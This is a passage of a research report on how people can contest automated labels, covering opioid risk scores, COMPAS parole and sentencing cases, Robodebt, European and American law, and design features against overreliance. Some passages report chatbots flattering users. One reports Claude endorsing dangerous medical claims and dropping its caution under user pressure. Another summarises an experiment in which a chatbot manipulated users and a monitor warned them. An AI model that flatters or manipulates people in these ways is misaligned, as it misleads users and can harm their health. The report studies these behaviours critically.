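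Despite these reasons, LGBTQ+ respondents reported using chatbots less than other respondents. On average across 15 scenarios, they were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used one, but there were only 13 other respondents, so the true difference could be close to zero. The gap was clearest for relationships, at 10 points. Transgender respondents were the most sceptical. Only 33 per cent of them felt positive about chatbots, compared with 73 per cent of other LGBTQ+ respondents. One respondent feared leaving a record that a government could use to track transgender people.

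Other respondents distrusted chatbots for the same agreeableness that made them comforting. One called them "too pro-me", and another thought that a chatbot would never question a user's own behaviour. A few discussed the position of the absent partner, which hardly features in the chat records. One felt that asking for advice about intimacy would violate the other person's consent, and another would end a relationship if they discovered that a partner had used AI to navigate it. Both may have been thinking mainly of privacy, but a partner who learns about such a conversation also learns that a chatbot judged them from someone else's account and that they had no chance to respond.

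General trust in machines explains only a little of people's willingness to defer to AI. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy, most of them under 26. "Algority" is their word for people's readiness to give algorithms the authority they might otherwise give human experts. In one scenario, respondents imagined being falsely accused of a crime and chose whether judges, a jury, an AI or some combination should try them. Those who trusted automation more were more willing to involve an AI, but the correlation was only 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Respondents who put more weight on obedience and tradition were slightly less willing (−0.11), so deference to AI does not seem to be an extension of deference to people.

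They also asked what should happen if an AI is consistently more accurate than the average human expert at a high-risk task. The options included letting the human overrule it freely, letting the human overrule it only with solid evidence, and replacing the human. People with higher and lower trust in automation gave broadly similar answers. Evidently, someone can trust a system and still want a person to be able to overrule it. The survey ended in January 2024, before many people had much experience of asking chatbots for personal advice, and its scenarios were hypothetical.

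Interviews give a better idea of what people fear when an AI assesses them. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) gathered the views of 20 people in Britain, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. The researchers described a prototype that questions emergency patients through a tablet, measures signs such as blood pressure, and suggests diagnoses for a clinician to approve, amend or reject.

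Several participants expected the system to disbelieve them. One worried that it would "find my stories less credible", and another that it would dismiss them because of their accent and English. A third thought it harder to assert one's case with a robot than with a human. None of them was describing experience with this system, and some based their expectations on how doctors had treated them. Their fears are still reasonable, because models in the tests with retold medical cases diagnosed less accurately when the same facts came in a patient's voice. Two participants saw an advantage in talking to a machine because they expected it to judge them less.

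### Help in challenging doctors and others

A chatbot can also strengthen an objection to a human authority. The patient whom the opioid software flagged lacked a phrase like "fragmented care". If she knew about the flag and described her year of changing doctors, a chatbot could supply the phrase in seconds. Four of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents said using AI made them feel better prepared to discuss treatment with professionals. A transgender man who had found conflicting information online about the effects of testosterone used a chatbot to get an overview. In Townsend and colleagues' study, one participant's doctors had sometimes not taken her symptoms seriously because of her gender. She hoped AI could correct this, provided it had not learned the same bias from its training data.

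Hobbs and colleagues suggest that chatbots may reduce epistemic injustice by helping people understand their own identity, as online communities have done. They cite a study of a Reddit forum where bisexual people worked out together how to describe lives that the usual categories did not fit. A chatbot can pass on the vocabulary such groups have created, but it is less clear whether chatbots can replace the process of creating that vocabulary, in which people discover that others have had the same experience.

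People can also feel prepared when they are wrong. In one cluster that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude validated dangerous medical claims and abandoned its caution after users pushed back. The users then dismissed the scientific consensus as corrupt. Joe Riley, the man with leukaemia who refused treatment until it was too late, also had a chatbot's support against his doctors. Such a conversation could leave a patient feeling more confident whether they had a neglected illness or a mistaken theory.

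What a patient brings to the appointment matters more than how confident she feels. A chatbot gives the doctor something to check if it helps her write down when each symptom began and ask which test would rule out lupus. But if it tells her that her doctor is dismissive, it has again judged an absent person after hearing one side, and the doctor can do little except deny it. The respondents who felt better prepared did not say whether their doctors responded differently, and nobody asked the doctors.

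## Cases and legal rights: contesting automated labels in medicine, courts and welfare

A patient who prepares her objection with a chatbot still has to take it to someone who can change the decision. Some disputes over automated labels in hospitals, parole boards and welfare agencies are well documented, and several governments now have laws meant to help the people such systems describe. Few of the programs in these disputes resemble a modern chatbot. One welfare program did little more than divide people's annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight.

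### NarxCare and refused painkillers

In August 2022 Elizabeth Amirault, a woman with chronic pain, was waiting in an Indiana hospital for a scan before a hip replacement. She told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. She recalls him answering, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she had been unable to get the opioid Percocet before, but nobody had mentioned a score. She read about it in a chronic pain Facebook group and concluded that having had operations and several doctors had counted against her.

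The score that Amirault heard about comes from NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product that displays the prescription records American states collect. The company's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the three Narx Scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, are percentile rankings that compare a patient's prescriptions with those of other patients in the same state. The number Amirault heard about was one of these rankings. A separate Overdose Risk Score, from 000 to 999, uses ten inputs from prescription records, such as the number of prescribers and the size of the doses. It is calculated by logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI, which gives each input a weight and combines them into a probability.

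Bamboo Health says that nobody should refuse a patient a drug solely because of these scores. It also says that the overdose score only compares a patient's record with those of people who died of overdoses, and does not predict whether the patient will overdose. This distinction is hard to maintain, because the comparison is useful to a doctor only if it relates to the patient's own risk.

Amirault's account is her own recollection, and the nurse practitioner may have had other reasons. In UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis*, another patient says her doctor told her that he could not prescribe pain medicine because an algorithm, NarxCare, had identified her as at high risk of overdosing. In both accounts the clinician treats the score as decisive. The company insists that the clinician decides, so a patient who objects to either of them can be referred to the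 other.

The company advises patients who think a refusal was wrong to talk to their doctor, or to contact the state's medical board or the administrator of the state's prescription database. Patients cannot open NarxCare, but they can request the data behind it and ask the administrator to correct mistakes, such as another person's prescriptions appearing in their record. This would not help the patient with the kidney stone, because her record is accurate. She disputes the conclusion people draw from it, and the database has nowhere to record her explanation.

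Her objection would matter less if the scores were very accurate. *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) discusses the one validation study the company relied on, which compared Narx Scores with patients' own answers to a substance use questionnaire. The scores had a false positive rate of 17 per cent and a false negative rate of 13 per cent. Misleadingly high scores were most common among people in worse pain and those who were widowed, retired, on leave or disabled. The study did not examine overdoses. The paper also cites research in which 20 per cent of patients whose records fitted a common definition of "doctor shopping" had cancer.

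Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the overdose score from the company's published description. Their models' precision, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, was between 1 and 32 per cent, whereas the company had reported 75 per cent. However, the researchers had to predict different outcomes from the company's, such as whether a patient received medication for opioid addiction, so the gap does not prove the company's figure wrong.

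That figure could mislead doctors even if it is right. The company developed the score on about 5,000 people who had died of an overdose and 500,000 who had not, so roughly one person in 100 had died. If it calculated precision on a similar sample, its reported results imply that the model flagged about 2,870 of the people who died and 960 of the others. Overdose deaths are much rarer among ordinary patients. If one person in 1,000 died and the error rates stayed the same, the model would flag about 287 people who die and 966 who do not in a group of about the same size, and its precision would fall from 75 to 23 per cent. This supports Hummel's description of the scores as poorly validated, but it doesn't show whether they reflect prejudice.

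NarxCare has avoided the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review that medical devices undergo before they go on sale. In Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), Bamboo Health says that NarxCare is exempt from FDA regulation because it makes no clinical recommendations. Wang and colleagues reply that, under the FDA's own guidance, software that produces a risk score for a condition is a medical device.

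### A wrong answer on a parole form

Glenn Rodríguez was sixteen when he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, in July 2016, a New York parole board refused to release him, although he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The board cited his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by a defence lawyer he had written to from prison, describes how he tried to correct the score.

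COMPAS is a commercial program that rates offenders using their records and a questionnaire partly filled in by an evaluator. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the weight of each answer secret, so a prisoner who found a mistake could not tell whether it had affected his score. Rodríguez, a prisoner, looked for evidence by comparing forms with other prisoners. He found a man whose answers matched his own except on question 19, which asks for the evaluator's opinion on whether the prisoner has significant disciplinary problems. Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes". When another prisoner was reassessed, his answer to that question changed from "yes" to "no" while every other answer stayed the same, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

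Rodríguez complained in writing. The coordinator responsible for the form agreed that the answer should change and wrote that "we need to make sure the original one isn't used". But nobody ran the assessment again, even after he filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went before the board with the same score. This time a commissioner remarked on how young he had been, and the board released him, although the wrong answer was still on file. The board may have accepted what he told it about the score, or it may have cared more about his age.

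Symons and Alvarado attribute the injustice in this case to the program's opacity. Secrecy did delay Rodríguez, and a prisoner with fewer acquaintances might never have learned how much question 19 mattered. But he had overcome that obstacle by September 2016, when the coordinator admitted the mistake. After that, he needed someone with a duty to correct the form before his hearing. He could also have asked why a parole board was relying on this score, since it predicted misconduct in prison, not behavior after release.

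### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge called him "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

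He appealed on three grounds: that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. On secrecy, the Wisconsin court pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check its 21 questions and answers about his record and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. He could therefore dispute the 12 arrests it listed, but not how many points an arrest should add.

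The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may consider the scores when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but they must not treat them as decisive and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, for example that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.

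Warnings are probably not enough. The report on Loomis already contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence was or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were factors in determining the appropriate sentence. The requirement of independent reasons is also easy to meet, since a judge considering prison can usually point to the crime and the defendant's record. Loomis's own case was weak on this point, because the trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged such a sentence.

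The court quoted guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department that shows a label can mislead even when every answer on the form is correct. An offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the program in about 10 per cent of cases. A defendant could reasonably ask staff to disagree with his score, but he would have to know that someone with no violent record can still score high for violence.

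### Robodebt

According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as 2010, and the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. The system, which involved no machine learning or secret formula, spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

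Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The data and the division are correct, but the label "overpaid" is wrong because the rule assumes that everybody earns a steady wage, which people who need benefits for part of a year generally do not.

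People who received a letter had to show what they had actually earned, sometimes with years-old payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department had markers for vulnerable people who were supposed to be exempt or get more help, but the markers often lapsed and staff applied them inconsistently. Private collectors pursued some of the debts.

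Some people appealed and won. Shorten, speaking as the minister later responsible for government services, told parliament that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had questioned the legal basis of income averaging from 2016 onwards (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful. But the tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, and they did not bind the department in other people's cases. The department did not appeal to the higher level, where a decision would have been public, and went on averaging other people's incomes.

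The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, then reduced the debts to zero and settled a class action in 2020, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The judge who approved the settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of her recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

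Compensation took longer, and a court approved a further settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that payments to about 125,000 people will be tax-free.

Robodebt's mistake took only basic arithmetic to explain, and a tribunal member explained it more than two and a half years before the government backed down. Better explanations of the system would have helped some people find the right payslips. But to stop the rule itself, people needed a procedure in which one successful objection applied to everyone with the same complaint, and a class action finally provided it.

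### Experts who present decisions they cannot change

Rodríguez's coordinator and Amirault's nurse practitioner both dealt with a person on behalf of a system that someone else had built. In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied this position in three organisations where experts had to present an AI's decisions to clients but could not easily overrule the AI. They observed the experts at work and interviewed both experts and clients.

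One of the organisations, a large German bank, handed its loan decisions to a machine-learning system in 2017. Until then, its loan consultants had decided on applications themselves and could approve a borderline one at a higher interest rate. The new system printed a page of reasons whenever it rejected somebody, but consultants often found the reasons baffling. One wondered how an applicant with an above-average income and no debts could be classed as financially unstable.

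Consultants feared that if they admitted that they depended on the system, customers would see no need for consultants, so they turned the screen away and gave their own reasons. One said it was convenient to blame a new income threshold, because the customer would not know any better. In one conversation that the researchers observed, a consultant told a customer that the problem was his credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted, and the customer answered, "Mhm, okay, weird." Another customer gave in, saying, "I guess you know best." Some customers tried a different bank.

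These customers had noticed that something was wrong and had said so, but the reason they objected to had not produced the decision. Proving a spotless credit history would not have helped a customer whom the system had rejected for something else. The consultants seldom learned that their explanations had failed, because most customers came once and did not complain.

At a biotechnology company, seed sorters also began by making up familiar reasons for an AI's decisions, such as the seeds' colour. But they dealt every week with the same supply-chain managers, who complained that "colour" did not help them decide where to send a batch. The sorters studied the system's images, ran small experiments on how the seeds grew, and learned to give explanations the managers could use. The explanations improved because people with some standing in the company kept questioning them.

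Better explanations did not always favour the person with a complaint. Managers used what the sorters told them to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds, saying the buyers had mistreated the seed. The managers may have been right, but the buyers were not at the meetings where the sorters and managers worked out what the images meant. The clients in this case were also colleagues of the experts, and nobody was judging them. A welfare claimant who writes to an agency once is much more like the bank's customers than like these clients.

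### What European law lets people demand

A customer rejected by that bank has legal rights against invented reasons. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

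Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both articles refer to automated processing rather than AI, so they would cover a scheme as simple as Robodebt.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* uses a distinction by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban between contestation rules and contestation standards. A rule sets the procedure in advance, including notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a standard states only that people may contest a decision and leaves the details to others. Article 22 is closer to a standard. It does not specify who should hear an objection or what would count as a good one, so a company can formally comply by using a reviewer who confirms every decision.

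The word "solely" creates a larger gap, because an organisation can argue that the right does not apply when an employee made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined how scoring worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective remedy, because the lender did not understand the score and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making a decision.

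In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be.

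Rodríguez had to reconstruct this kind of information from other prisoners' forms. The bank consultants' invented thresholds would fail the test, since the system had not applied them. The ruling also treats secrecy differently from *Loomis*. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much of it the person may see.

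The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit, jobs, benefits and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output. It also names automation bias as a tendency these people should remain aware of. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since planted errors misled the doctors in the Qazi trial even after a 20-hour course on AI. Article 14 gives no rights directly to the person the output describes.

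Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they suffer a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system. They can demand a clear account of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right still applies when a judge or caseworker is involved. However, the right covers only an explanation, and the person has to challenge the decision itself under another law.

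The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules but relies on their definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably be of little use before then.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the legal grounds for processing personal data. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. People who have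 received an automated decision therefore have similar rights in Britain and the EU, and the main change is that more organisations in Britain can automate decisions.

The United States has no general equivalent, so people depend on constitutional rights such as those Loomis invoked, sector-specific laws, and a few state laws. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will apply to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. These businesses will have to give notice and explain on request how they used the technology. They will also have to let people opt out, though in many cases they can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The regulations do not bind courts or state agencies, so they would not have helped Rodríguez or the targets of a scheme like Robodebt.

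Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, entitled people to the reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later delayed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued about narrowing it, so the rights people have in Colorado may differ from those in the original text.

### The three hypothetical cases under these laws

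If the patient with the kidney stone were in an EU country, the hospital would say that her treatment decision was not solely automated, because a doctor made it. She could answer with the SCHUFA ruling if the doctor drew strongly on the flag, as the nurse practitioner in Amirault's story apparently did. But a court might not extend a ruling about lenders to a doctor, who has examined the patient and has a professional duty to use their own judgement. Article 86 may not help her either. Its right to an explanation applies to the uses on the Act's list, which include emergency triage, but most medical software counts as high-risk under separate rules on medical devices, and the right does not cover that software.

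She also has to know about the flag before she can use these rights. European law requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions, but a hospital that believes its doctors make the decisions will see no reason to mention the flag. The law thus protects her least when a doctor is nominally in charge but follows the software anyway, a pattern found in experiments on automation bias.

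The defendant is better off in one respect, because his case already has a hearing, a lawyer and a judge who must listen. If a court applied the reasoning in *Loomis* to bail, he could see his score, correct the record and explain that he missed one court date because he was in hospital, but he could not find out how many points the missed date had added. In Europe, a separate directive covers automated decisions in criminal justice. It also restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a judge's involvement would again limit his rights. The ordinary right to be heard helps him more than any of the laws about algorithms, provided that his lawyer has time to use it.

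Most of these rights do not apply to the woman whose chatbot said "gaslighting", because the chatbot gave her a description and made no decision about her. Any decision to leave her partner is her own, however much the description influenced it. The AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but she already knew that. This exclusion is hard to avoid, because a right to contest every description would also cover horoscopes and advice columns. But it leaves her with very little legal protection in a setting where people now seek many judgements about their lives.

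Her partner has slightly more legal recourse. Under the GDPR, he can ask the chatbot's company for the personal data it holds about him and demand that it correct inaccuracies. But he would first have to learn of the conversation, and the company may not be able to find him in it if she only called him "my boyfriend". The company could correct a wrong date more easily than a word like "gaslighting", which is partly a judgement. If she later produced the conversation in a family court, he could respond to it, and the judge would have to hear them both.

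### How often people appeal and win

Nobody collects general figures on challenges to automated labels. The best numbers come from related fields, such as American health insurance, where insurers increasingly use algorithms to review requests for treatment. KFF, a research organisation, found that in 2023 insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures do not show which refusals involved an algorithm.

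The 82 per cent success rate can't be applied to all refusals, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help. But the refusals that nobody challenged probably include many mistakes. About 306,000 appeals succeeded, while about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If one in five of those would have been overturned on appeal, another 565,000 refusals were wrong, nearly twice the number of successful appeals.

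An agency can also misread a low number of appeals as a sign that its decisions are sound. Most of Robodebt's targets never reached a tribunal, and people who paid without protest looked the same in the department's records as people who really owed the money.

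## Design features that keep an AI's interpretation open to challenge

A right to contest a decision helps only the few people who use it. Designers can act earlier, by choosing what a doctor or a chatbot user sees first and what they must do before the AI's label appears. They can also decide who can correct the label. Researchers have run many experiments on features that make people think before they accept advice, but very few on procedures for getting a label changed.

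### Wording a label as information

The wording of a label affects whether people treat it as information or as an instruction. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Some participants also saw advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

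Without advice, participants' choices showed no detectable bias. When the biased model recommended an action ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and the gap for Muslim men was similar. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, neither gap appeared.

The drawback is that people can also give a flag less weight when it is right. Clinicians followed an unbiased model's flags less strongly than its recommendations, and the other participants did not detectably respond to its flags. Descriptive wording also does not guarantee independent judgement. "High risk" of opioid misuse is a description, yet the nurse practitioner in Elizabeth Amirault's account treated Amirault's score as a reason to refuse. Participants in the experiment lost nothing by ignoring a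 flag, whereas a doctor who ignores one may have to defend that choice if the patient overdoses.

The wording of a system's output can also state what the system predicts and how often it is right. If a judge's form read "six in ten defendants with this score missed a hearing" instead of "high risk", the judge would be less likely to take the score as a prediction of violence. This requires a reliable estimate of the error rate, which a bail program can get from past cases. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a review of why people rely too much on language models, points out that these models cannot yet express uncertainty reliably. If a chatbot put a percentage on its interpretation of a partner's motives, the number would only add false precision.

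### Showing the evidence before the verdict

People may also notice an error more easily if they see the evidence before the label. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products they might buy for a friend, such as a camera and a dog leash. After reading a description, participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after seeing some reviews. Whichever came first anchored their opinion. Reviews could still shift an opinion formed from a summary, but not vice versa. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated the summary's influence on them.

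For the patient with the kidney stone, this suggests showing the doctor her prescriptions before the flag. The doctor would have to spend some time reading them, and a result about dog leashes may not carry over to a medical record. The finding about unnoticed influence is also a reason not to rely on doctors to report whether a flag affected them.

A display can also show what would change the verdict. Glenn Rodríguez's form, for instance, could have shown what his score would have been with the opposite answer to question 19. However, people can use this information to work out which answers to fake. It also covers only the facts that the system uses, so a display for the opioid software would also have to list what the score leaves out, such as why a patient changed doctors.

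General warnings about AI errors and biases also have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context that such warnings made people less likely to absorb an AI's bias. The timing of a warning may also matter. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation and used an animated dog to alert them when it detected manipulation. People followed the chatbot's steering 71.7 per cent of the time without warnings, and 53.7 per cent of the time when they got a plain warning as the steering happened.

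Hardly anyone in any group could point out the manipulation, and four in five participants never marked a single manipulative message, although they could. A warning can therefore make people more cautious without giving them an objection they could raise with someone else. Each group had only about 30 people, and the benefit might fade as people stop noticing repeated warnings. A monitor's false alarms can also turn people away from accurate advice.

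### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

People often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of an AI's competence, and checking the explanation takes effort. Explanations may therefore do less than many designers hoped to help people spot faulty reasoning in an AI's advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with language models' answers to questions, adding an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows the paper's results for how accurate participants were when the model's answer was wrong.

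| Added to the wrong answer | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources helped them reject wrong answers, and participants who had sources spent longer on the task, especially when the answer was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this benefit, perhaps because a fluent explanation made checking seem unnecessary.

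Explanations do help when they are easy to check. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023, across five studies with 731 people, that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when verifying the answer took less effort than working it out alone. For example, checking a route drawn through a maze is much faster than finding one. Incomplete explanations may also help by leaving people some of the work. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced people's reliance on incorrect suggestions when they looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar.

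By this standard, "four prescribers in twelve months" is a useful explanation of the opioid flag because the doctor can easily ask the patient about it. "He denies it to make you doubt your memory" explains the word "gaslighting" poorly. It only restates the accusation, and the woman cannot check it, even with a verification button like Liao and Sundar's.

### Recording one's own view first

People who notice a possible error may not trust their own judgement enough to object. Cognitive forcing features address this by making people think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. Doctors used similar devices before AI, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs".

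Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test with AI. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

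When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those with a forcing feature. Forcing features raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI got 49 per cent right on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The forcing features did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

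Across all questions, accuracy was 56 per cent without forcing and 57 per cent with it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the questions it got right from about 72 to 67 per cent. People apparently rejected some good advice along with the bad. If the gains and losses stayed the same for an AI that was wrong on one question in ten, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points. The case for applying it to every answer therefore weakens as systems become more accurate.

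Later results are mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before accepting its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking them what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and combining the two questions may have been counterproductive. In the trial with the animated dog, people who had to write a response to each warning followed the chatbot's steering 63.0 per cent of the time, not reliably different from people who saw a plain warning or none.

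The most discouraging result comes from psychiatric emergencies, the setting closest to the opioid flag. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in these emergencies with a biased AI. Three forcing features failed to reduce the AI's influence. A person who has no better way to predict violence may gain little from a pause to think.

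In the model in *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), people who see an AI's recommendation before making their own judgement lean towards it, whereas combining separate judgements works better on average than using either alone. Writing down a first judgement also lets everybody compare it with the final decision, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. If the doctor notes "severe pain, no sign of misuse" before he sees the flag, and then refuses a strong painkiller, the patient can ask what in the flag changed his mind.

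Recording an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people reluctant to change it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people recorded an answer and their confidence in it before seeing a different answer from an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. This reluctance is useful when more confident answers are more likely to be right, but harmful when a doctor's first answer reflects a prejudice.

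Friction also annoys people. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants considered the less effective question more helpful. Companies that choose features by user ratings will therefore tend to remove the effective ones. In medicine, constant interruptions can produce alert fatigue, and the review *Who Does What?* reports that forcing sometimes makes automation bias worse. It seems sensible to reserve these features for labels that could cause someone to lose treatment, liberty or a relationship, and to leave them out of low-stakes uses such as recipe searches.

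Forcing may also benefit some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues compared participants who enjoy hard thinking with those who don't. Both groups got much better at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy hard thinking reliably improved on the harder task of also finding the best substitute. But Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between such groups in a study of loan decisions, so it is unclear how much this trait matters.

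### Rival interpretations and questions before labels

A person who records their own view still needs words for it, and most forcing features don't help them find any. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these features make people think harder about the machine's recommendation but still explain only that recommendation. It proposes "hypothesis-driven" support, in which the system helps people weigh the evidence for and against several possibilities. The doctor would see "opioid misuse", "fragmented care" and "treatment for several painful conditions", each with the prescriptions that fit it and those that don't. The patient then wouldn't have to come up with the phrase "fragmented care" herself.

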